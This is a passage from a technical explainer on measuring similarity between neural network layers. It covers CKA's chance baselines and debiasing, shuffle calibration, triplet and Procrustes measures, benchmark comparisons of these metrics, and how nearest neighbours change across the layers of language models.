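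They also propose a Quadruplet Similarity Index, which compares the distances within separate pairs, such as whether A is closer to B than C is to D. This detects some changes of scale that the triplet index misses. For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large, and the last moves to D + 1. Every point's nearest neighbour stays the same and the triplet index stays at 1, but the quadruplet index falls to 1/3. The size of this fall depends on exact ties, since the gaps in the two pairs become equal. If the last point moved to D + 1.01 instead, the quadruplet index would stay at 1, even though the second pair would have shrunk by almost as much.

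Soares and colleagues prove that both indices have a chance value of one half for independent representations without ties, regardless of the number of inputs or coordinates. A triplet score of 0.8 means 80% of the comparisons agree, against 50% for unrelated layers. The indices are also practical for large samples, because researchers can estimate them from random triplets or quadruplets. About 18,500 are enough to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, however many inputs there are.

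Outlying inputs have little effect on the triplet index. In the experiment that moved 2% of the points, the index stayed at about 0.94 on the synthetic data, the lowest value the theory allows. In the 100-token text where one token has a very long vector, the index for two otherwise unrelated layers would be 0.51, barely above chance.

The indices do this by ignoring the sizes of distances, so they too can miss a group moving much further away. They also give little weight to close neighbours. With 1,000 texts, only about 2% of the triplets centred on a text involve any of its ten nearest neighbours. If the ten nearest neighbours of every text swapped places with the next ten, mutual kNN with k = 10 would be 0, but the triplet index would be 0.9998. A triplet score close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the layers agree on each text's nearest neighbours.

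The indices also do not protect against rogue dimensions. The proof of robustness limits the effect of changing a small share of the inputs, but a rogue dimension is oversized in most of them. If one coordinate largely determines the distances at both layers, it also determines their order, and the triplet and quadruplet indices will be high even if the layers have nothing else in common.

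## How high would the scores be by chance?

Two layers can have a CKA of 0.80 even if their hidden states are unrelated. CKA's chance value depends on the number of inputs and coordinates, whereas the triplet index's is always one half. A raw CKA score therefore means little until we know what unrelated data of the same shape would give.

### Why random data score high under CKA

Suppose each of n inputs has d independent random numbers at one layer and d unrelated ones at the other, all with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA is the cosine between the two layers' centred Gram matrices. Centring hardly matters here, so we only need the typical size of the matrices' entries to estimate CKA.

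An input's dot product with itself is a sum of d squares, which comes to about d. The dot product of two different inputs averages 0, with a variance of d. When we multiply matching entries of the two matrices and add them up, the n diagonal entries contribute about d² each and the rest cancel. The sum of squared entries in either matrix is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from everything else. So

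$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n}$$

For a width of 4,096, the score expected by chance is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.09 with 40,960. The whole score comes from the diagonals of the two layers' similarity matrices, where each input is similar to itself.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested how width affects CKA between random matrices with 1,024 inputs. They kept one matrix at 1,024 coordinates and widened the other from 10 to 250,000. An approximation they quote for unequal widths predicts that CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

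Real hidden states are usually a less extreme case, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The same calculation then holds if we replace d with the participation ratio D, which estimates how many directions the data effectively varies in.

| Effective directions (D) | Chance CKA, 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 40,960 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
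| 50 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Holmström and colleagues found that two components covered 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B. D is therefore at most about 2 in that model, and the baseline for 1,000 inputs is about 0.002. But D can change a lot with depth. In Pythia-160M, for example, a single component dominates the variance after layer 4 but not at the input or after the final normalisation. The baseline can therefore differ between layers of one model, even though they all have the same width.

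The inflation also affects layers that are related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, in their model, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the relationship between the layers. If two layers of width 4,096 had equal variance in all directions and a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs, we would measure about 0.85 with 1,000 inputs.

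Mutual kNN has a much lower baseline. If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours at one layer has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on its list at the other, so the expected score is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With k = 10 and 1,000 inputs, the nearest-neighbor overlap expected by chance is 0.01 at any layer width. Even a low score can be far above chance. Koepke and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.008 between an image model and a language model, with k = 10 and 15 million pairs, which is about 12,000 times the chance value.

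### Removing the diagonal

The inflation comes from the diagonal, so debiased CKA sets the diagonal of both Gram matrices to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Its baseline is 0 for any width and number of inputs, and scores can be slightly negative. In the example above, it would give about 0.25 instead of 0.85. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their paper, but researchers still publish results with the ordinary one.

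Murphy and colleagues show how much difference the correction can make. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures, using fMRI for 720 pictures and MEG for 1,854. They then shuffled the recordings so the pictures no longer matched. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and hardly at all for MEG, so almost none of the original score depended on which picture a person saw. Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about 0 for MEG.

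Debiasing doesn't change how CKA weights directions, so a rogue dimension can still dominate the score. It can remove the effect of massive activations, but not reliably. In the earlier 100-token text, the first token alone put ordinary CKA between two otherwise unrelated layers above 0.9999. That token's enormous dot product with itself lies on the diagonal, which debiased CKA leaves out, so the score falls to about 0. This only works because the first token is at right angles to the others. If the other tokens vary even a little along its direction, their dot products with it are large, and debiased CKA includes them because they are off the diagonal, so it is still safer to leave the first token out.

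### Measuring the baseline by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline instead of deriving it, which works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation matrix, so that each input is paired with a random other one, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times, for example.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the original, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. About 5% of the scores lie above it.
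4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

In the example with a measured CKA of 0.85, the threshold τ would be about 0.80 and the calibrated score about 0.25, which is again the value for unlimited inputs. Shuffling leaves the geometry of each layer intact, so the threshold reflects the number of directions in which that layer varies. On synthetic data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The procedure takes only about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA with 200 shuffles.

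The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when the layers are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for grouped inputs, such as several passages from one document, and recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. The assumption also fails for the tokens of a single text. In the 100-token example, nearly every shuffle pairs the first token with an ordinary one, so CKA drops to almost 0. The calibrated score therefore stays above 0.999, although the layers share only an outlier in the same position.

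### Searching over many layer pairs

Researchers who compare two models often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above a typical one if the scores vary. Deeper models therefore look more alike simply because they have more pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with random data for models of 2 to 128 layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score did not remove the inflation.

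They solve this by calibrating the maximum itself. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, record the highest score over all pairs for each shuffle, and use these maxima to set the threshold. A search for the most similar pair of layers within one model would need the same calibration.

This correction can be too strong if the baseline varies between layers. Suppose the best pair scores 0.50 with a baseline of 0.10, while another pair scores 0.45 with a baseline of 0.40. Calibrated against its own baseline, the best pair would score 0.44. Calibrating the maximum uses the higher baseline of 0.40, which lowers the calibrated score to 0.17. Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of the maximum grows with effective dimension, and they argue that this affected a prominent result about convergence between models.

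### Do more capable models become more alike?

That result concerns the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images and taking the highest score over all layer pairs. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the image model.

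| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under both kinds of measure, all 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than shuffled data, so the models do share some global structure. The dispute is about whether they share more of it as they improve. Linear CKA still shows a weaker trend, with a correlation of 0.45.

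The row for debiased CKA suggests that the search over layers has a large effect on the scores. This measure already corrects for inflation from width, so its fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably comes mostly from calibrating the maximum over layers. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family. When they compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

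The September 2026 reply *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues) makes a different objection, that mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. Mutual kNN is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how far apart they are. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length.

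After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as mutual kNN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here each distance is scaled by its own model's typical large distance, and τ now sets the tolerance. If the scaled distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1.

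| Tolerance (τ) | Local score kept | Global score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable, since a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The increase with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

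The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that the models share. The tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual kNN with k = 1, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there is no established trend with size.

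Language models compared with each other can show the opposite pattern. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, correlated the distances between texts across pairs of 16 models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but about 0.10 over only the closest pairs, with neighbourhoods of 0.5% of the sample. As they note, this is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who asked how agreement changes with capability. Two models can agree more on broad geometry than on close neighbours even if only the agreement on neighbours grows as models improve. Part of the gap may arise because nearby pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which makes their order more sensitive to noise.

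### Layers of one model beat a shuffle almost automatically

A shuffled baseline tests whether two representations are related at all. We already know that two layers of one transformer are related, because they process the same inputs and the later hidden state is a sum that includes the earlier one.

Suppose ten layers each add random noise that is 30% as long as the first hidden state and varies along the same directions in the same proportions. With many inputs, CKA between the hidden states before and after the ten layers is

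$$\frac{1}{1 + 10 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.53$$

The shuffled baseline is close to 0, so the score stays at about 0.53 after calibration and is highly significant, although the layers have computed nothing useful.

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) describes this effect in image networks. Neighbouring layers had high CKA when measured after the residual addition, which the paper attributes to the residual connections. When measured before the addition, layers were mostly similar only to themselves.

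Comparing what each layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the running sum itself, avoids this problem. In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA identified the corresponding transformer sublayer 86.0% of the time when it compared sublayer outputs and 73.6% of the time when it compared the residual stream. The outputs of attention sublayers were also more similar to each other than to the outputs of MLP sublayers, a difference that the running sum could easily hide.

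### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Similar inputs tend to stay similar in the early layers of any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with two image networks whose weights they had randomised with different noise. The networks' first layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned version. The small sample of only 20 images probably inflated both scores too.

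Their correction subtracts the part of each layer's Gram matrix K that the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, K⁰, can predict:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

They choose α̂ to make the remainder as small as possible, then compute CKA from the two remainders after a technical adjustment. CKA fell to 0.43 for the randomised pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

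They also tested the corrected CKA on XLM-R by fine-tuning copies in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model if its language was more similar to English. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version, though four languages are a small test.

The correction works less well in deep layers. Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish 50 pairs of trained image networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA identified all the trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified at most 28%. In the last four blocks, corrected CKA identified at most 4%. Subtracting the previous layer's similarity instead of the input's helped in some deep blocks, but Cui and colleagues warn that this discards information from all the earlier layers.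 Both corrections also remove similarity that exists because two layers preserve something real about the inputs, so they suit questions about what the network has added.

### Untrained networks and equal depth gaps

The scores of an untrained copy of the same model give a baseline for the architecture. The copy has the same residual connections and receives the same inputs, so only similarity above its scores can be due to training. This baseline can be high. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found a CKA of nearly 1 between the first layers of trained and untrained image networks.

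Untrained copies of Pythia-160M lacked the dominant direction that appeared in the trained model. A trained language model could therefore score above an untrained baseline just because one token has a massive activation, so the comparison should leave out such tokens.

Other pairs of layers in the same model are another baseline. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reports that before fine-tuning, CKA in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was high between adjacent layers and fell gradually as layers got further apart. To judge whether layers 24 and 28 are unusually similar, we should therefore compare them with other pairs four layers apart.

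Because the residual stream grows with depth, later pairs of layers score higher by chance than earlier pairs the same distance apart. If every layer adds an independent vector of equal length, varying along the same directions, CKA between the inputs to layers l and l + g is about l/(l + g). That gives 0.67 for layers 8 and 12 but 0.86 for layers 24 and 28. The later pair would need to score clearly above 0.86 to suggest that the model's representations had begun to settle.

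## Which measures track what the model does?

Two layers of one model almost always score above a shuffled baseline, so a score far above chance doesn't show that a measure responds to the differences that matter. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey that lists more than thirty measures. Nobody knows the true similarity of two layers, so researchers test the measures indirectly. They check that the score changes when they alter something known to affect the model's behaviour, and that it stays the same when they alter something irrelevant.

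### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, call a measure sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and specific if it ignores changes that don't. They tested linear CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, a classical measure that earlier work on neural networks had mostly overlooked.

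To compute the Procrustes distance, centre both representation matrices and scale each one so that its squared entries sum to 1. Then rotate or reflect one matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other, and add up the squared differences that remain:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_R \|Y - XR\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here R is any rotation or reflection, and the last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The distance is 0 when some R maps X exactly onto Y, and 2 when XᵀY is zero.

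Procrustes distance is invariant to the same transformations as linear CKA but is less dominated by the strongest directions. Suppose a layer has one direction with 80% of the variance and ten faint ones with 2% each, and we delete the faint ones. CKA between the original and the remainder is 0.997 out of a maximum of 1, while the Procrustes distance is 0.21. This is because CKA weights a shared direction by the square of its variance, and Procrustes weights it by the variance itself.

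That isn't enough protection against a massive activation. In the earlier 100-token text, the first token accounts for 99.75% of the variance, so two layers that are otherwise unrelated have a Procrustes distance of at most 0.005.

For the specificity test, Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for pre-training, and expected corresponding layers to be close. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Under Procrustes, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers of the same model only when those layers were four or five apart.

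The sensitivity test removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The change counted as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between models with different random seeds. With nothing removed, the classifier's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for chance.

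| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the layer's 768 components remained. Deleting the smallest components first is the hardest case for CKA, but it is a realistic one. Holmström and colleagues used low-variance directions to identify a token's language in Qwen3, and deleting those directions would hardly change CKA.

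### Ranking differences in behaviour

These two tests depend on intuitions about what should matter. Ding and colleagues replaced those intuitions with measurements. They collected sets of representations that differ in a known way and took the most accurate one in each set as the reference. They then computed every other representation's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy between the two. Under a good measure, representations farther from the reference should have larger accuracy gaps. The table gives the rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) between distance and accuracy gap for BERT models.

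| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Question answering (classifier) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Film reviews (classifier) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Film reviews (classifier) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, unfamiliar sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
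| Both seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it never came last, though it led in only one row. The averages over all the language tests are close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

The first two rows are the closest to a comparison of layers, since each set contains all 12 layers of ten models. They are also the easiest to do well on, because classifier accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed. A score that only counted how many layers apart two representations are would probably do well too.

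The HANS row undermines the assumption behind the specificity test. HANS checks whether a model wrongly assumes that one sentence follows from another because they share words. A hundred BERT models, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the part of HANS used here ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures tracked some of that difference, using only hidden states for ordinary sentences. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to the pre-training seed, tracked it best. Some of that sensitivity therefore reflects real differences in behaviour.

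None of the measures worked well when both seeds varied. The result was similar for image networks, where the correlation with accuracy on corrupted photographs across 100 small ResNets was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. When the set contained different layers as well as different seeds, the correlations with classifier accuracy were between 0.36 and 0.51, well below those for BERT.

### Twenty-four measures, six tests

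*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and to models of text, images and graphs. Its language models are BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and pairs of sentences (MNLI).

Two of the six tests use models that differ only in their training seed. One checks whether models with lower similarity scores differ more in accuracy, and the other whether they differ more in their predictions for individual inputs. Three tests group models by how they were trained: on true or random labels, with or without a shortcut that gives away the answer, and with different amounts of altered text. Models should have higher similarity scores with others in their group than with models in other groups. The last test concerns the distance between layers.

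The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews, using the hidden state of the token that feeds the classifier. The scores for accuracy, predictions and layers are rank correlations. The scores for labels, shortcuts and altered text are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. Given the group sizes, a random measure would score about 0.29 on labels and shortcuts and 0.44 on altered text.

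| Measure | Accuracy | Predictions | Labels | Shortcuts | Altered text | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes without scaling | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
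| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The Jaccard measure is the intersection-over-union version of mutual kNN. Of these six measures, it was the best at identifying which models relied on a shortcut, but it was barely above chance at separating models trained on true labels from those trained on random labels.

CKA ranked first overall among the 24 measures on the language tests, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no measure is best in general. For language models, they suggest CKA or distance correlation, which compares tables of distances much as CKA compares tables of dot products.

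Ranking first in language reflects only modest performance, though. CKA was unrelated to differences in accuracy between BERT models on film reviews. For SmolLM2, its correlation with differences in predictions was 0.52 on film reviews but only 0.08 on sentence pairs, so a measure that works for a model on one task can fail for the same model on another. Chance also affects these correlations, because ten models give only 45 pairs. The standard error would be about 0.15 even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because each model appears in nine of them.

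The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the matrices were scaled to the same overall size. Without this scaling, the score for labels rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The overall length of BERT's hidden states evidently carries information about whether the model memorised its training data, and every measure that ignores scaling discards that information.

Except in the layer test, Klabunde and colleagues compared only the last hidden layers of separate models, because they could use the models' predictions to check what the models had learned. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about comparisons between layers of the same model. Hinostroza and colleagues' removal experiments test such comparisons more directly, and in those experiments the cosine score explained little of the loss in accuracy.

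### Should nearer layers be more similar?

The sixth ReSi test does look inside a single model. For any four layers in order of depth, i ≤ j < k ≤ l, it requires that

$$m(i, l) \le m(j, k)$$

where m is the similarity score. Layers 3 and 9, for example, should be no more similar than layers 4 and 7. The reasoning is that more transformations lie between the outer pair.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that skip connections could violate this assumption, so they took hidden states only after complete transformer blocks, where no connection bypasses the point of measurement. But nearby layers still share more of the residual stream's terms than distant ones, so layers that only added random noise would also satisfy the inequality.

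The results suggest that the test is easy to pass in language models. CKA satisfied 93 to 98% of the inequalities across the three language models and two datasets when each text was represented by a single token. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly on film reviews, even though it did no better than chance on labels and its correlation with differences in predictions had the wrong sign. Even a measure that reduces each layer to one number, the average cosine between the inputs' vectors and their mean, had a correlation of 0.96 with layer distance, the same as CKA. That number essentially measures anisotropy, and comparing it between layers does not show which inputs are close to which.

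The assumption that closer layers are more similar can also be wrong. If an early block adds a massive activation and a late block cancels it, the states before the early block and after the late block may resemble each other more than either resembles the states in between. A measure that correctly reported this would score worse on a test that relies on the assumption.

### Comparing several layers at once

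A model's accuracy depends on all of its layers, so comparing models by their last layer alone may not be enough. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines several layers of each model before comparing the models. The method comes from diffusion geometry, which describes a dataset using random walks between its points.

They start from a layer's centred Gram matrix K for n inputs and turn it into a table of probabilities:

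$$P = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha K$$

The first term gives every input the same probability, 1/n. The second raises the probability of stepping between similar inputs and lowers it for dissimilar ones, with α small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of P sums to 1. CKA computed from P is the same as CKA computed from K, because centring removes the uniform term and scaling by α does not change CKA.

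Alternating diffusion (AD) combines layers by multiplying their tables, so that a walk takes one step at each layer in turn. The walk becomes likely to go from one input to another if some intermediate input is close to the first at one layer and close to the second at the next. AD-CKA and AD-DistCorr are the CKA and distance correlation between the two models' products.

The table gives rank correlations on the ReSi film-review models. The last row shows the best result in each column from the 24 single-layer measures.

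| Measure | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, SmolLM2 | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, last layer | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| AD-DistCorr | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Best single-layer measure | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

AD-CKA tracked accuracy best in both models, though its lead in SmolLM2 was only 0.01. AD-DistCorr was clearly the best at tracking predictions in SmolLM2, but in BERT both new measures tracked them less well than ordinary CKA.

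Khandait and Gerken combined different layers depending on the target. For accuracy they used layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT, and for predictions only layers 11 and 12. They conclude that tracking accuracy calls for layers from across the network, while tracking agreement on individual outputs calls for the deepest ones. The SmolLM2 results support this only weakly, because the layers used for accuracy were 17, 21 and 24 of 24, all in the last third of the network, and those for predictions were 21 to 24. If they chose the layers using scores on the same models, some of the improvement is also due to that choice.

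Taking two steps at a single layer left the CKA correlations unchanged or slightly lower in all four columns, so the gains seem to come from using more layers rather than from longer walks. An average of ordinary CKA over the same layers would have been a useful comparison.

On the antonym and numerical stress tests, where Ding and colleagues had found little correlation for any measure, AD-CKA reached 0.41 and 0.20. The best earlier scores were 0.24 and 0.12. (These are the figures that correspond to Ding and colleagues' Spearman correlations; the column labels in the newer paper appear to be swapped.)

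Multiplying layers worsens the problem of dominant directions. The rows of K sum to zero, so the uniform terms drop out and the product for two layers contains K₂K₁. Suppose one direction has twice the variance of another at each of five layers, and each direction arranges the inputs the same way at every layer. In ordinary CKA, the first direction counts 4 times as much as the second. Multiplying the five layers raises that ratio to 1,024. A rogue dimension that persists through the network could therefore determine AD-CKA almost alone.

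### What should a score track?

These benchmarks treat behaviour as the standard, but researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should track behaviour. If it should, we could compare behaviour directly and skip the hidden states. Ding and colleagues object that any handful of tests will miss some differences. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data often diverge on unfamiliar data, as the HANS results show, and a measure of the hidden states might reveal this before anyone thinks of the right test. Klabunde and colleagues add that a difference in predictions may come from the final classifier rather than from the representation. Conversely, Davari and colleagues could retrain a network to produce almost any CKA map with little change in accuracy.

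A second option is to compare the information that two representations contain. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X similar if neither tells us anything about X that the other doesn't:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

Here I is conditional mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another once a third is known. The paper treats this as a strict ideal and then moves to practical, continuous metrics. Taken literally, the ideal is too permissive for comparing layers. If every text in a sample has a distinct hidden state at both layers, each state identifies its text, and the two layers count as equivalent no matter how much computation lies between them.

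One way to avoid this is to compare only the information that a linear readout can extract. Harvey and colleagues assume that whatever a linear readout can recover from one layer is readily available to the next. They show that a small Procrustes distance between two layers guarantees that their best readouts are close on average, but the converse holds only when the data vary in few effective directions.

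CKA averages this agreement over random targets, most of which are unrelated to the model's task. In the earlier example where a layer adds a sentence-type coordinate three times as large as its language coordinate, CKA is 0.11. But if the only target is the language, the readouts from the two layers agree perfectly, and if the target is the sentence type, the first layer has no readout. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target like this when testing a specific hypothesis. They also show how to find the targets on which two layers agree most and least, which would show how widely agreement varies around the average.

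The remaining position is that the geometry of a representation is worth measuring in its own right. Measuring it requires no choice of task, and the invariances are explicit. But Harvey and colleagues cite recurrent networks that solved the same task in similar ways but had different geometry, and work showing that geometry can depend on incidental factors such as the order in which a network learned its tasks. The case for measuring geometry is stronger within a single transformer, because its later layers have fixed weights. However, those weights also determine which changes in geometry have any effect, and none of the measures in these benchmarks takes them into account.

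## Do the measures agree on where representations stabilise?

Two published studies of Llama-3.1-8B seem to disagree on where representations stabilise. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses CKA to compare how layers organise vocabulary directions, and finds that the model largely completes its first transition by layer 4 of 32 and then keeps much the same geometry until the final layers. But when Wolfram and Schein looked for the nearest neighbours of one text in the same model, layers 10 and 30 had none in common. Both results can be correct, because the studies compare different things and CKA can stay high while nearest neighbours change.

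### Nearest neighbours change through most of the network

In their full comparison, Wolfram and Schein ran 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the same 2,048 web texts. For every pair of models, they computed mutual kNN with k = 10 between each layer of one and each layer of the other. They identified nearest neighbours by the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the texts' last tokens.

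The highest scores lay along the diagonal, so a layer 30% of the way through one model was most like a layer about 30% of the way through the other. This pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models, even under a test that allowed for the similarity of nearby layers. It also appeared with k = 1. If a layer of Llama matches a middle layer of Gemma but not a late one, Gemma's neighbourhoods must change between those two depths.

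At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the neighbours of the article on ice climbing seemed to depend on mentions of Twitter. Six of the article's ten neighbours at layer 30 of Llama were also among its ten at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B. Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature that linked these later neighbours, though there may be one.

In the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the late layers of each model resembled many late layers of the other. This suggests that neighbourhoods change less in the late layers, but the evidence is indirect. Two Llama layers could each share half their neighbours with the same Mistral layer but share none with each other, because each could match a different half.

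The pattern also depends on the inputs:

- **Random strings.** With 2,048 strings of 100 random characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers of different models resembled one another, because both grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers differed between models.
- **Translations.** When one model read English passages and the other read their German translations, similarity was lower and the diagonal was weak.
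- **Instructions.** The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B were similar at all depths on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts that test instruction following.

On random strings, the neighbourhoods apparently move away from their early arrangement and then return to something like it. Comparing only the first and last layers would miss the change in between.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, directly measured neighbour overlap between consecutive layers. They studied transformers trained on proteins (ESM-2) and images (iGPT), and averaged the hidden states over all positions in each protein or image. In the protein models, consecutive layers shared about half their neighbours in the first 40% of the network. The overlap then rose above 90% in the larger models before falling in the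 final layers. In the image models, it rose more gradually, from about 70% to 90%, and also fell at the end.

Layers far apart can have very different neighbours even if consecutive layers share 90% of theirs. If each layer replaced a random tenth of every neighbour list and no old neighbour returned, two layers 20 apart would share only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of their neighbours. It would therefore not be surprising for a single text to have no neighbours in common between layers 10 and 30.

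The late changes in the protein models also made neighbourhoods less useful for identifying distant relatives. Valeriani and colleagues measured how often a protein's neighbours came from the same superfamily, a group with common ancestry, after excluding its closest relatives. The share was about 0.8 in the stable middle layers and 0.4 in the last hidden layer.

### CKA can show a plateau across most of the model

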